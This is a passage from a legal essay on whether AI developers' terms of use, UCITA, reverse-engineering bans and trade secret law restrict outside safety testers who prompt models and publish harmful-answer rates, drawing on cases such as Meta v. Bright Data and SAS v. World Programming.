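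To get Meta's Llama models from the official source, a user must click to accept the terms, but Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing. In *ProCD*, the Seventh Circuit observed that someone who found a copy of the discs in the street would not be affected by the licence, although copyright would still limit what they could copy. A tester who downloads weights with the licence missing, and does not know of it, is in much the same position. A tester who knows the model's origin has a weaker case in practice, although knowing that a licence exists does not amount to accepting it.

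A software agent may click "accept" on a page that no person sees, which complicates the question of whether the tester agreed to the terms. Most states, including California, have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. (UCITA has its own rules on assent.) A lab that tells an agent to open test accounts would therefore have difficulty arguing that it did not agree. It has a better argument if it asked the agent only to gather information and the agent signed up unprompted, because the agent's act must still be legally attributable to the lab. The usual dispute over type size would make little sense if the agent reads the page's underlying text, since the size and colour of the words do not affect what it reads.

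### Testing without logging in

Some chatbots can be used without an account. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable* describes a notice at the bottom of ChatGPT's home page stating that anyone who messaged ChatGPT agreed to its terms. The notice named the act that counted as agreement, so it did better on the second part of the test than ClassPass's screens. But Grok's chat page had almost the same wording and failed because of its layout, so a court would have to look at the page as the tester saw it.

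A tester without an account can also argue that a passing visitor doesn't expect a contract. Proskauer's *Why a Transaction's Context Matters* (2025) reports a case in which an online shopper was not bound by terms placed just below the "Place Order" button. This argument is weaker for a lab that returns every day for a month than for someone who asks a chatbot three questions.

The best-known ruling on logged-out access is *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (January 2024). Bright Data, an Israeli company, used automated tools to collect data from Facebook and Instagram and sold it. It had accepted Meta's terms when it opened corporate accounts for purposes such as marketing, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta v. Bright Data Ruling Has Important Implications for Webscraping Activities*. *Facebook suffers big loss in lawsuit against data scraping company* (2024) reports that Bright Data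 conceded that the terms bound it while it had those accounts. But Meta could not show that Bright Data had collected data while logged in.

Judge Edward Chen held that Facebook's terms did not prohibit collecting public data while logged off, even by a company that had once agreed to them. He rejected Meta's argument, recounted in JD Supra's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*, that anyone who visits Facebook "uses" it and so is bound by the terms. Meta's claim failed despite a clause that, as Quinn Emanuel describes it, purported to ban scraping for ever.

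The *Bright Data* decision gives no general permission to ignore a site's terms by logging out, though a tester who has an account but runs the tests while logged out would naturally cite it. The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, and AI developers have worded theirs more broadly. OpenAI treats any use of its consumer services as agreement, and Anthropic applies its Usage Policy to anyone who submits inputs. Bright Data also collected pages that were already public, whereas a tester makes the developer's computers generate new answers. The same judge had earlier ruled for LinkedIn on a contract claim against another data collector, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta*.

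### People who never agreed

If the university lab publishes its 3 per cent figure, a newspaper that never accepted the developer's terms can report it without breaching them. A second lab can download the first lab's 20,000 answers and score them again. Neither the newspaper nor the second lab has promised the developer anything about those answers, even if the first lab broke its contract to obtain them.

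A second lab that opens its own account to repeat the experiment is bound by the terms, at least for the prompts it sends. Outsiders also run some risk if they cause someone else to breach the terms. Meta sued Bright Data for interfering with its contracts as well as for breaking them, and a developer could try an interference claim against a newspaper that paid an account holder to run forbidden tests. A newspaper that only reported the results after they were published would run much less risk.

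### When a researcher binds a university

An organisation can accept online terms through whoever signs up on its behalf, as Bright Data did with its corporate accounts. Whether a university has done so depends on the law of agency, which sets out when one person can make contracts for another. A researcher has actual authority to accept terms for the university if, for instance, its purchasing rules allow staff to buy online subscriptions. Many universities let only a central office make contracts, and a researcher there who signs up anyway lacks actual authority.

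The university may still be bound if its own conduct led the developer reasonably to believe that the researcher could act for it. The researcher's claim to have authority is not enough, and a university email address probably isn't either, since students have them too. The university can also become bound by approving the contract afterwards, for example by learning of the account and continuing to pay for it. Courts tend to be more reluctant to bind public universities in these ways, because state law often specifies which officials may sign contracts.

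If the terms do not bind the university, the researcher who clicked to accept them may be personally liable to the developer, either as the contracting party or for claiming authority they did not have.

The lab in the running example used a paid account. If the researcher ticked a box beside the terms, the developer can almost certainly show a contract with the researcher, and also with the university if it authorised the purchase or knowingly paid the bills. If the page only showed a link to the terms, whether there is a contract depends on the page's layout and on whether anyone at the lab had read them. A lab will find it hard to testify that nobody had read the terms if it sent 20,000 prompts and published a careful study.

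## UCITA and its rules for mass-market licences

The conflicting decisions in *Step-Saver* and *ProCD* left software sellers unsure whether their standard licences bound customers. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) was meant to settle this question with one statute for every state, but only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. In those two states, the act makes standard terms easier to enforce. Virginia's version also limits terms that stop users from discussing a product in public, which could help a safety tester who wants to publish.

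### From Article 2B to two state laws

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of state appointees, writes model statutes that take effect only where a legislature enacts them. In the early 1990s the conference and the American Law Institute began work on Article 2B, a proposed addition to the Uniform Commercial Code for information technology contracts. Article 2B became UCITA. Spooner (2001), in *The Validation of Shrink-Wrap and Click-Wrap Licenses*, writes that one clear objective of UCITA was to settle whether shrink-wrap and click-wrap licences were valid.

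The Institute withdrew before the conference's annual meeting in July 1999. The members it had appointed to the drafting committee declined to work on the replacement, as Kaner reported in *Closing Notes on UCITA* (1999). The two bodies sponsor the Code jointly, so the draft could no longer become part of it. The conference renamed the draft UCITA and approved it as a separate act on 29 July 1999.

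Virginia became the first state to enact UCITA, on 14 March 2000, but delayed its effect until 1 July 2001. Maryland's governor signed that state's version on 25 April 2000, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Adopts Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*. Maryland's law was the first to take effect, on 1 October 2000.

By then the act had many opponents. Kaner lists the attorneys general of 25 states, including California and Maryland, along with librarians, magazine publishers, consumer advocates and large software customers such as insurers. The Federal Trade Commission submitted a highly critical analysis. In January 2002 a working group of the American Bar Association called the act "extremely difficult to understand" and said its members could not agree on what some sections meant.

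That summer the conference adopted 38 amendments, which Kaner reviews in *The UCITA Amendments*, including new provisions on public discussion and reverse engineering. The amendments did not persuade the bar association, and in February 2003 the conference withdrew its request for the association's approval. A bill to adopt UCITA, *An Act relating to computer information transactions*, was still before the Nevada Legislature that March. In August the conference stopped promoting UCITA, and no other state has enacted it.

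### Why supporters wanted it and critics did not

Ray Nimmer, a law professor and UCITA's principal drafter, argued that licensing needs its own contract law. Someone who sells a lawnmower gives it up, but the owner of a program can license it to any number of customers and still keep it. A licence therefore has to define what each customer may do, and Nimmer (2004), in *A Modern Template for Discussion*, treats those limits as part of the product. He also considered the existing case law on licences unorganised and inconsistent.

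Nimmer also thought that UCITA gave customers some benefits. Intellectual property law often treats a licence as little more than the owner's promise not to sue. UCITA presumed that the customer had a right to use the information, and it added an implied warranty that a program was of ordinary quality, though sellers could disclaim it. Spooner also argues that sellers would have to charge more if they negotiated with every customer.

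Critics objected most to customers seeing the terms only after paying. Kaner, a lawyer who also taught computer science, describes a customer who cannot get the licence before paying and cannot find detailed comparative reviews because other licences forbid them. The customer then loses the right to a refund by clicking "OK", before finding out whether the program works. The law professor Jean Braucher also criticised sellers for withholding terms they could easily disclose in advance.

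The bar association's working group wanted sellers to make all their terms available before payment, and pointed out that sellers could post the terms on their websites. UCITA's drafters replied that this requirement would create substantial costs and risks. Kaner was unconvinced, because makers of consumer goods had been showing customers their warranty terms before sale since 1975.

Nimmer makes a good argument for a separate law of licensing. It explains why a licence might limit copying or the number of users, but does much less to explain why a seller needs to withhold the terms until after payment or stop customers from publishing what they find.

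### Which contracts the act covers

Virginia's current text is the *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* in the Code of Virginia. Its section numbers follow those of the model act, so model section 105 becomes § 59.1-501.5. The act applies to agreements to create, modify, transfer or license information in electronic form, but excludes several kinds of transaction, such as financial and insurance services.

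UCITA's definition of a licence expressly includes access contracts, which are agreements to access another person's information processing system electronically or to obtain information from it. A contract to use an AI programming interface fits this description well, because the customer sends a prompt to the developer's computers and receives text generated there. The drafters were probably thinking of online databases, but they defined an information processing system as any electronic system for creating, generating, storing or processing information.

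UCITA defines a mass-market licence more narrowly than everyday usage does. Every contract between a merchant and a consumer counts as a mass-market transaction. Other transactions count only if the seller offers the information to the general public on much the same terms and the customer acquires it in an ordinary retail deal. Among these other transactions, site licences and access contracts do not count.

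A person who chats with a hosted model about household matters has a mass-market licence, while a researcher who opens an account for work does not, even if both clicked through the same terms. A hobbyist who tests models at home may still be a consumer. Kaner warned in 1999 that the mass-market rules would not cover many small businesses, although supporters had presented the rules as a new protection for them.

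### Agreeing, reviewing and returning

Under § 59.1-501.12, a person who knows of the terms, or has had an opportunity to review them, can agree by signing, or doing the electronic equivalent, with the intention of accepting. The person can also agree by acting intentionally with reason to know that the seller may infer agreement from the act. The Ninth Circuit requires conduct that unambiguously shows agreement, so Virginia's wording seems easier for a developer to satisfy.

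The developer can prove that a tester accepted the terms by showing that the tester used the service and that nobody could have done so without clicking to accept. It does not need a record of the click itself. Under the act, a term also need not be conspicuous or separately agreed to unless a particular section requires it, so a reverse-engineering ban deep in the document can bind someone who accepted the document as a whole.

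A customer has an opportunity to review the terms only if the seller presents them in a way that ought to draw a reasonable person's attention and lets that person read them. For online transactions, § 59.1-501.14:1 describes some layouts that are sufficient. For example, the site may put a prominent link to the terms close to the instructions for obtaining the information, provided it does nothing to prevent customers from printing or saving the terms. The faint notice at the foot of Grok's sign-up page probably would not have counted as prominent.

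Customers who can see the terms only after they have to pay generally have an opportunity to review them only if they can reject them and get a refund. The Code of Virginia's *Mass-market license* lets mass-market customers who reject such terms recover reasonable return expenses as well as the price. The seller may also have to pay for restoring a computer that the installation altered.

The refund rule has an exception that suits AI developers. A seller need not offer a refund if the deal is mainly for something other than a copy, it is not a mass-market transaction, and the parties had reason to know that terms would follow after access began. A professional lab's access contract can meet all three conditions, so the lab might have to accept terms it first saw after paying, with no statutory right to a refund.

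Like the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, UCITA can bind people to terms that their software agents accept. But the agent must have had an opportunity to review the terms, in a form that a reasonably configured agent could react to. A link that a person would see but the agent could not process might fail this test. The rule covers agents that the user selected to make agreements or carry them out, not those selected only to gather information.

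### When a court can refuse to enforce a term

If a contract or one of its terms was unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, when it was made, a court can refuse to enforce the contract, enforce it without that term, or limit the term's effect. Before deciding, the court must let the parties present evidence of the term's commercial setting, purpose and effect. A safety lab could then explain why outsiders test models, and the developer could explain what it fears from extraction or misuse.

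The main safeguard is section 105, which the Code of Virginia titles *Relation to federal law; fundamental public policy*. Subsection (a) acknowledges that federal law can override the act. Subsection (b) lets a court refuse to enforce a term that violates a fundamental public policy, but only to the extent that the interest in enforcing it is "clearly outweighed". The word "clearly" favours the developer in a close case. The test is almost identical to the one courts already used under general contract law.

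Maryland's legislature gave courts more grounds for refusing to enforce a licence term. The Maryland Code's *Relation to federal law; fundamental public policy* (2013) makes a term unenforceable to the extent that it would vary federal copyright rules that parties cannot vary by agreement, and it expressly mentions the provisions on fair use. FindLaw's copy of the section, current to January 2025, contains the same rule. For mass-market licences, *Maryland Commercial Law Section 22-209* also directs courts to weigh public policies "concerning competition or innovation". A consumer in Maryland could cite that phrase against a ban on reverse engineering, but a lab with an access contract would have to rely on the general public-policy section, which doesn't contain it.

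### UCITA did not ban reverse engineering or benchmarking

Virginia's UCITA does not ban reverse engineering, although Nextgov's *Gilmore signs UCITA* (2000) reported, when the governor signed the act, that it "outlaws reverse engineering". The table of contents in the Code of Virginia's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* has no section on reverse engineering or benchmarking, and nothing in the act forbids a customer from doing either if the licence permits it. Someone who breaks a licence term breaches a contract but does not commit an offence under UCITA.

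The act strengthened the bans that sellers wrote into their own licences. It defined a contractual use term as an enforceable term that limits the use or disclosure of licensed information, or access to it. The 1999 text of section 307(b) treated use outside a licence's express limits as a breach. Kaner concluded that bans on reverse engineering and on publishing benchmarks had become "presumptively enforceable", which left the customer to persuade a court that public policy or some other rule made them unenforceable.

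Kaner's reading seems right, though the definition is circular, since a term counts as a contractual use term only if it is enforceable. He worried that bans on reviews would deter journalists even if courts eventually rejected them, as he expected after several expensive cases. Until then, as a lawyer, he would have advised journalists more cautiously. He made a similar point about engineers, who would have to wait years for courts to weigh the policies case by case. Courts have since enforced some reverse-engineering bans under ordinary contract law, without relying on UCITA.

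The conference responded to both complaints in 2002. Its UCITA Standby Committee's *Agenda* (2001), a working paper for a meeting that November, had already listed public criticism and reverse engineering as separate topics.

#### Public discussion

The new section 105(c) makes a term unenforceable to the extent that it stops an end-user licensee from engaging in "otherwise lawful public discussion" of the information. The section applies where "a copy of computer information in its final form" is generally available. A seller can still enforce terms that protect its rights under other laws, including those on trade secrets and defamation.

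The summary *Amendments to UCITA approved* described the change as making terms that prohibit criticism unenforceable. The amendment's text does not go that far, and Kaner identified several gaps. A seller might argue that a program with frequent updates never reaches its final form. The drafters reject that reading in their official comments, but legislatures do not vote on the comments. Sellers had also complained at the November meeting about unfair reports by competitors and journalists, so Kaner wondered whether "end-user" would exclude such critics. A seller could also use the licence to declare a product's operating details trade secrets, then treat a negative review as disclosing them.

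Virginia already protected public comment under mass-market licences, and in 2004 it adopted the wider model rule, which also covers other licences. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Trade and Commerce* (2004) summarised the change as barring end-user licences from prohibiting or limiting lawful public discussion.

#### Reverse engineering for interoperability

Section 118(b) of the 2002 model text allows some reverse engineering even if the contract forbids it. Someone who lawfully obtained the right to use a copy of a program may analyse the parts needed to make an independently written program work with other programs. Those parts must not have been readily available already, the analysis must be "solely for the purpose of enabling such interoperability", and no other law may prohibit it. Kaner objected that engineers also take programs apart to find security holes and repair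 defects, which the exception does not cover.

Virginia did not adopt even this limited exception. The matching section of its code, § 59.1-501.18, contains only the word "Reserved". The Virginia General Assembly's *Computer Services and Uses* lists the sections that the 2004 act amended or added, and none of them is on reverse engineering.

| Rule | 2002 model text | Virginia | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
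| Court may refuse a term against fundamental public policy | § 105(b) | § 59.1-501.5(b) | § 22-105(b) |
| Contract cannot ban lawful public discussion | § 105(c) | § 59.1-501.5(c), in this form since 2004 | None in § 22-105 |
| Reverse engineering for interoperability allowed | § 118(b) | Not adopted | Apparently not adopted |
| Express protection for mandatory rules of copyright law, including fair use | None in § 105 | None in § 59.1-501.5 | § 22-105(a)(2) |

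### Choice of law and the bomb-shelter statutes

UCITA lets the parties choose which state's law governs their contract, even if that state has no connection with them or the deal. Courts elsewhere usually expect such a connection, or at least a reasonable basis for the choice. Opponents feared that sellers across the country would write Virginia or Maryland law into their licences and so spread the act to states that had refused to pass it.

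Several legislatures responded to UCITA with laws known as bomb-shelter statutes. Iowa passed the first in 2000, followed by North Carolina and West Virginia in 2001 and Vermont in 2003. When a computer information agreement chooses the law of a UCITA state, these statutes typically let residents of the enacting state, and businesses with their principal place of business there, avoid that choice and have the contract interpreted under their home state's law.

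The protection is narrow. A North Carolina lab could use its state's statute against a developer whose terms chose Virginia law, but not against one whose terms chose California law, because California never enacted UCITA. The statutes also do not address the restrictions themselves, so a court applying North Carolina law might still enforce a ban on reverse engineering.

Under Virginia's choice-of-law rule, a clause in a consumer contract that chooses another state's law cannot override Virginia rules that the parties may not change by agreement. This protection does not cover a lab that tests models for professional purposes. If a contract names no governing law, Virginia's act applies Virginia law.

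### The few decided cases

UCITA has produced very little case law, and the best-known decision went against the company trying to enforce its terms. In *Cvent v. Eventbrite* (2010), Cvent, which sold event-planning software, accused Eventbrite, a competitor, of using automated tools to copy venue listings from its website. Cvent's terms of use were a browsewrap, behind a link in fine print at the bottom of the page. Cvent relied on UCITA to enforce them, but a federal judge in Virginia dismissed the contract claim because Cvent had not alleged facts showing that Eventbrite knew, or should have known, of the terms.

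In *AvePoint v. Power Tools* (2013), by contrast, another federal judge in Virginia refused to dismiss a software company's claim that a competitor had broken the licence on its program. The judge was ruling before trial and had to take the company's allegations as true, so the decision did not establish that a restriction on studying or testing a program is valid.

Nimmer claimed in 2004 that courts outside Virginia and Maryland were already using UCITA. The Washington Supreme Court had done so in *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), where a building contractor blamed a faulty program for a bid that was $1.95 million too low. The court enforced a licence that limited the seller's liability, and found UCITA's approach to terms that arrive after an order instructive even though Washington had not enacted it. A developer could still cite UCITA in a state that has not enacted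 it, but only as a non-binding argument, and a weaker one than in 2000 because the campaign for states to adopt it collapsed in 2003.

### The university lab under Virginia law

Suppose the terms in the running example choose Virginia law. The lab's agreement with the developer is an access contract, so UCITA applies. The lab is not a consumer, so it does not have a mass-market licence.

If the researcher ticked a box to accept the terms, the developer should easily be able to prove agreement. If the sign-up page only displayed a link to the terms, the lab probably had an opportunity to review them if the link was prominent and near the sign-up instructions. The developer could then argue that the lab agreed by opening the account and using it for weeks. *Cvent* would help the lab only if the link was easy to miss and nobody at the lab had read the terms.

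It makes little difference whether the tester is a university. The Code of Virginia has a special rule for nonprofit educational institutions, *Licenses to nonprofit libraries, archives or educational institutions*, but it covers classroom use, lending and preservation of tangible copies, and does not mention access to a hosted system.

The lab would also have trouble escaping the ban on reverse engineering, if questioning a model counts as reverse engineering. Virginia never adopted section 118, the exception for reverse engineering done to make programs work together. Even if it had, the exception is for someone with the right to use a copy of a program, and the lab has only the right to send prompts. Measuring harmful answers also doesn't serve the exception's purpose. The lab would have to argue that the ban is unconscionable, that it violates public policy or that federal law overrides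 it.

The lab's position on publication is better. Where a contract gives access over a period of time, the Code of Virginia's *Access contracts* lets customers use the information they obtain without restriction, unless a contractual use term or some other law limits them. That default would favour publishing the score if the terms contained no benchmark ban, but the developer in this example has one, so the lab would rely on the public-discussion rule in § 59.1-501.5(c). That rule is not limited to mass-market licences, and a published safety report is public discussion in the ordinary sense.

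The difficulty is that the rule requires a "copy" to be generally available. The Code of Virginia defines a copy as a medium that holds information and lets someone use it, directly or with the help of a machine. The lab could argue that the developer's servers hold such a copy and that anyone with an account can use it. The rule does not require delivery, which the act defines separately as a transfer of possession or control. The developer could reply that access contracts are a separate category because their customers get no copy, and that the drafters could easily have mentioned access if they had wanted to include these contracts.

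The developer's reading is more natural, but the lab's is defensible, especially since the rule exists to protect discussion of products that the public can use. The lab's argument is weaker if it relies on the model's answers. The lab does receive copies of them, but the developer generated each answer for one customer and did not make it generally available.

The argument would be much easier for a lab that downloaded an open-weight model, because the developer has released a copy to the public. Virginia's rule would protect a report on that model even if the licence forbade publishing benchmarks. The rule would not excuse the testing itself, so a developer could still sue the lab for breaking a ban on altering the weights, and the lab would need another defence.

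Two of the gaps Kaner identified matter less for AI safety testing than he feared. A university that uses a model in order to test it is an end user on any ordinary reading. A rate of harmful answers discloses little about how the model works, so the trade-secret exception is a greater risk for someone who publishes a chatbot's hidden instructions.

A developer might also try to contract out of the public-discussion rule in subsection (c), but a court should be reluctant to allow it. The developer could argue that parties can vary most of the act by agreement, and that § 59.1-501.15 lists the public-policy test in subsection (b) among the provisions they cannot vary, but not the public-discussion rule. However, every ban on publication is itself an agreement, so the rule would never apply if agreement were enough to displace it.

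A lab could lose its account even if it won a dispute over publishing its results. Under the Code of Virginia's *Remedies*, a developer may discontinue access after a material breach or whenever the agreement allows it, and it can cancel access rights without notice. The act restricts remotely disabling a customer's software, including by requiring 45 days' warning, but these restrictions do not apply when a host only discontinues access.

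### What changes under California law

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms generally specify California law, and that choice would normally be enforceable under Virginia's act. California has not enacted UCITA, so UCITA's definitions of access contracts and mass-market licences do not apply there. A court would probably apply general contract law instead.

If the sign-up page had only a notice and a link, the lab would have a slightly stronger argument that it never agreed to the terms. The Ninth Circuit's stricter test for inferring agreement from conduct would apply instead of Virginia's more permissive rule.

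On publication, the lab can no longer rely on § 59.1-501.5(c). It would have to use California's general public-policy rules, since the separate laws against suppressing consumer reviews are a poor fit for professional testing. It could also argue unconscionability. California courts look for unfairness both in how the contract was made and in its terms, and strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. A take-it-or-leave-it form helps the lab show that the contract was made unfairly, but courts will have less sympathy for a university with lawyers than for a consumer.

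The choice of law affects the reverse-engineering ban least. Neither state has adopted UCITA's interoperability exception, and federal copyright law applies in both. The public-policy test in Virginia's act is close to the one that courts elsewhere apply without a statute. The choice of law therefore matters most to a lab that wants to publish against a developer's wishes. A Virginia lab that opens a business account with OpenAI ordinarily gives up its state's rule on public discussion by accepting the terms.

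## Whether questioning a model counts as reverse engineering

Lawyers read a ban on "reverse engineering" in two ways. The narrow reading covers getting at a program's code, usually by decompiling or disassembling it. The broad reading also covers running a product and watching what it does to learn how it works. Someone who sends prompts to a hosted model never reaches its code, so the narrow reading doesn't cover most outside testing, though the broad one might cover some of it.

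Software companies argued over the term "reverse engineering" long before AI developers adopted it. An older article for company lawyers on Mondaq notes that litigants have applied it to acts ranging from decompiling to monitoring data as it moves around a machine. It advised sellers to list the acts they wanted to forbid. The most useful precedent is a long legal dispute over statistical software, because American and European courts judged the same conduct under the same licence and reached opposite results.

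### A rival built by observation

SAS Institute, a North Carolina company, sells software for analysing large datasets. Its customers write programs in SAS's own language and need compatible software to run them. World Programming, a British company, saw a market for another product that could run the same programs. Between 2003 and 2009 it acquired twelve copies of the SAS Learning Edition, a cheaper version for students that worked like the full system but processed only a limited amount of data. To finish installing a copy, the user had to click "Yes" to a licence that banned reverse engineering and allowed use only for "non-production purposes".

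World Programming's developers ran SAS programs through SAS's Learning Edition and their own product, then changed their own code so that its output matched more closely. They had no access to SAS's source code and did not decompile the Learning Edition. Several SAS customers later switched to World Programming's product.

A safety lab does something similar when it puts a set of questions to a model, but it then publishes a score, whereas World Programming built a competing product.

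### The Fourth Circuit's broad reading

SAS sued in both countries. In the American case, the two sides agreed that the licence was a valid contract and did not dispute what World Programming had done, so the outcome depended on what the licence terms meant. Under the licence, customers could not "reverse assemble, reverse engineer, or decompile" the software or otherwise attempt to recreate its source code. World Programming argued that the ban covered only decompiling and other ways of getting at the source code. SAS argued that it covered any analysis of a product to learn how it was designed or built in order to make a copy or an improved version.

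The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina, agreed with SAS. Judge Wilkinson's opinion in *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2017) relied partly on dictionaries. The Oxford English Dictionary defines "reverse engineer" as examining a product to determine its "construction, composition, or operation", usually to make something similar. Merriam-Webster's definition also describes studying a thing to make something like it. World Programming could not point to a technical dictionary with a narrower meaning. A 1990 paper on software terminology defined reverse engineering as analysing a system to identify its components and their relationships, and to represent it in another form.

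The court also reasoned that if "reverse engineer" meant only decompiling and reverse assembling, it would add nothing to a clause that already banned both. North Carolina courts try to give every word of a contract some effect. SAS's chief executive had testified that people very commonly use the phrase for the conduct World Programming described. The judges replied that this showed that decompiling is one kind of reverse engineering, not that it is the only kind.

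World Programming's textual argument was stronger than it appears in the opinion. The clause ended by forbidding customers to "otherwise attempt to recreate the Source Code", and "otherwise" implies that the earlier verbs also describe ways of recreating source code. The court didn't discuss that word. The redundancy argument is also weaker than it looks, because people who draft licences often use overlapping verbs to be safe.

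Even so, the decision establishes only that watching a program in order to imitate it can be reverse engineering. The court did not have to decide whether watching a program in order to report its faults also counts. It found a breach because World Programming had studied SAS's program to reproduce what it did in a rival product. SAS's proposed definition included the aim of making a copy or an improved version, and both dictionaries mention a similar product, although the Oxford definition includes it only as the typical aim. The court's other ground for finding a breach, the limit to non-production purposes, also depended on the competing product.

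The competing product also explains the size of the award. The jury set the damages for breach of contract at $26,376,635, which covered the profits SAS had lost before the trial and expected to lose afterwards. North Carolina's statute on unfair and deceptive trade practices then tripled the figure to $79,129,905. The tripling did not follow from the breach alone, since the jury had also found that World Programming obtained the licence by fraud and violated the statute. A safety tester that does not compete with the developer takes no sales from it, so these figures are a poor guide to what the tester might owe.

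### The opposite result in Europe

While the American case was under way, the High Court in London asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the Software Directive, a 1991 law on copyright in computer programs. A 2009 directive has since replaced it with the same rules on these points:

- **Observing and testing.** A person with the right to use a copy of a program may "observe, study or test the functioning of the program" to determine the ideas and principles behind it. The person must do so while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program as they are entitled to do.
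- **Decompiling.** A lawful user may reproduce and translate the code where this is indispensable for making an independently written program work with other programs. The information must not already be readily available, and the user may decompile only the parts needed.
- **Contrary terms.** A contract term that takes away either right is null and void.

In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for World Programming on the main points in *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd*. It held that copyright in a program does not protect what the program does, because protecting functions would let companies monopolise ideas at the expense of technical progress. It also held that SAS could not use its licence to stop a licensee from working out the program's underlying ideas by loading and running it as the licence allowed. This applied even though World Programming had a purpose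 the licence excluded.

In the final High Court judgment in *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2013), Mr Justice Arnold found for World Programming on everything except the copying of parts of SAS's manuals. The Court of Appeal agreed with him, and in July 2014 the UK Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

The European courts did not need to decide whether to read "reverse engineer" narrowly, and did not do so, because the directive protected World Programming's conduct whether or not it counted as reverse engineering under the licence. The American and European courts disagreed about whether a seller may forbid this kind of study at all. Wilkinson wrote that the policies of North Carolina and the EU were "in clear conflict" and that an American court did not have to give way to the European one.

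SAS's licence chose North Carolina law, and its ban applied "except to the extent applicable laws specifically prohibit such restriction". The English courts applied the directive despite the choice of law, but the American courts applied North Carolina law, which has no equivalent rule, so the exception did not protect World Programming there. A European tester with a good defence at home could therefore lose in an American court. But SAS could point to World Programming's American sales, so a foreign university that only publishes research would have a better argument that the case should be heard elsewhere.

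The United Kingdom has kept these rules since leaving the EU. Section 50BA of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets a lawful user of a copy of a program observe, study or test the program under the same conditions as the directive. Any term that purports to forbid this is irrelevant. Section 50B gives a similar right to decompile for interoperability.

### Whether the European rights cover a hosted model

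OpenAI's European consumer terms, as updated on 11 May 2026, ban reverse engineering and decompiling, along with any attempt to uncover the services' source code or "underlying components", according to ConductAtlas' *No Reverse Engineering of OpenAI Systems*. OpenAI's business agreement, which Irish law governs for European customers, makes an exception where applicable law prohibits such a ban.

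An exception of this kind helps a tester only if some other law already protects the test. If the directive protects it, the ban is void to that extent even in a contract with no exception. With or without an exception, the tester has to show that the directive applies to someone who has an account but no copy of the model.

The wording of the law favours the developer. The directive protects a person with the right to use "a copy", the British statute protects the lawful user of "a copy", and the ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union concerned someone who had obtained a copy. The right is also an exception to copyright, and a tester who only sends prompts copies nothing that would need an exception. A developer can therefore argue that the directive does not apply to a contract for an online service.

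A tester can answer that the directive requires a right to use a copy, not possession of one. Every subscriber has a right to use the copy on the developer's servers, and each prompt causes that copy to run. The directive's preamble supports this reading, because it refers to anyone with "a right to use a computer program" and doesn't mention a copy. So does the Court's view that the rule is meant to stop owners from using licences to protect ideas that copyright doesn't cover. A developer protects such ideas by contract when it keeps its program on a server and its terms ban users from studying it.

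A court that followed the wording closely would probably side with the developer, but one that gave more weight to purpose could side with the tester. The 2012 ruling doesn't settle this, because World Programming had installed its copies. It would be odd if a user who copies the whole program had a guaranteed right to study it and one who copies nothing did not, though the legislators who wrote these rules in 1991 were thinking of programs on customers' machines.

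It is also unclear whether a model is a "computer program". The software that feeds a prompt through the model clearly is one. The weights are a file of numbers, and a developer could argue that the directive does not cover them. A tester would reply that the directive covers programs "in any form" and that the numbers determine what the system does. This matters most for open-weight models, because a person who downloads one has a copy and otherwise largely meets the directive's conditions.

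Even if a court extended the right to hosted models, a lab would still have to show that it was testing to determine the model's underlying ideas and principles. A developer might object that measuring how often a model gives harmful answers doesn't reveal those ideas and principles. But that objection would undercut the developer's own claim that the lab reverse engineered the model, since it is hard to see how a lab could do that without trying to learn how the model works.

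The Court's ruling may not cover jailbreaks. The Court protected acts that the licence permitted, even when the licensee performed them for a forbidden purpose, and World Programming ran ordinary SAS programs. A developer could argue that its terms never permit prompts designed to defeat a safeguard, so sending one is a forbidden act whatever its purpose.

The right to decompile is of very little use to safety testers, even if they hold the weights. It covers only interoperability, much like the exception in the later version of UCITA. Users may not share what they learn unless the interoperable program requires it, so the right would not cover publishing a report.

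### Why US trade secret law allows reverse engineering

A developer might also accuse a tester of taking a trade secret. This claim can bring harsher remedies than a contract claim, and the developer can bring it against people who never accepted its terms. The main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, applies to people who acquire secrets by "improper means", such as theft and bribery. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) quotes the act's statement that the term "does not include reverse engineering".

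The law lets people discover a trade secret by fair means, such as buying the product and taking it apart, because companies would otherwise have much less reason to seek patents. An inventor with a patent can stop others from using the invention for a limited time, but must publish it in return. A company that keeps its method secret publishes nothing and can keep its advantage indefinitely, unless somebody discovers the method.

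Trade secrets in AI can include model weights, training methods and the hidden instructions that developers give to chatbots. The developer of a hosted model keeps all of these on its own computers. Because the user never receives the model, prompting it is harder to compare with taking apart a product bought from a shop. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* leaves open whether collecting a model's outputs to rebuild its abilities is misappropriation or "merely a novel form of reverse engineering".

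In *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, notes that courts in software cases have found automated data collection to be an improper means of acquiring trade secrets, especially where the terms of use forbade it. In *Compulife v. Newman*, for example, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, condemned the use of a bot to collect insurance quotes from a website, although any visitor could obtain individual quotes. By that reasoning, a developer could ban reverse engineering in its standard terms and then treat a breach as misappropriation.

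Hrdy argues against this result in *Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2025). As Rutgers Law summarises the argument, federal law makes reverse engineering legal, and a clause in a standard contract cannot turn it into misappropriation under state law, because the Constitution gives priority to federal law where the two conflict. The developer of a publicly distributed model could still sue the person who broke the terms for breach of contract, but it could not use the clause to claim trade secret remedies or to pursue outsiders who later used the information.

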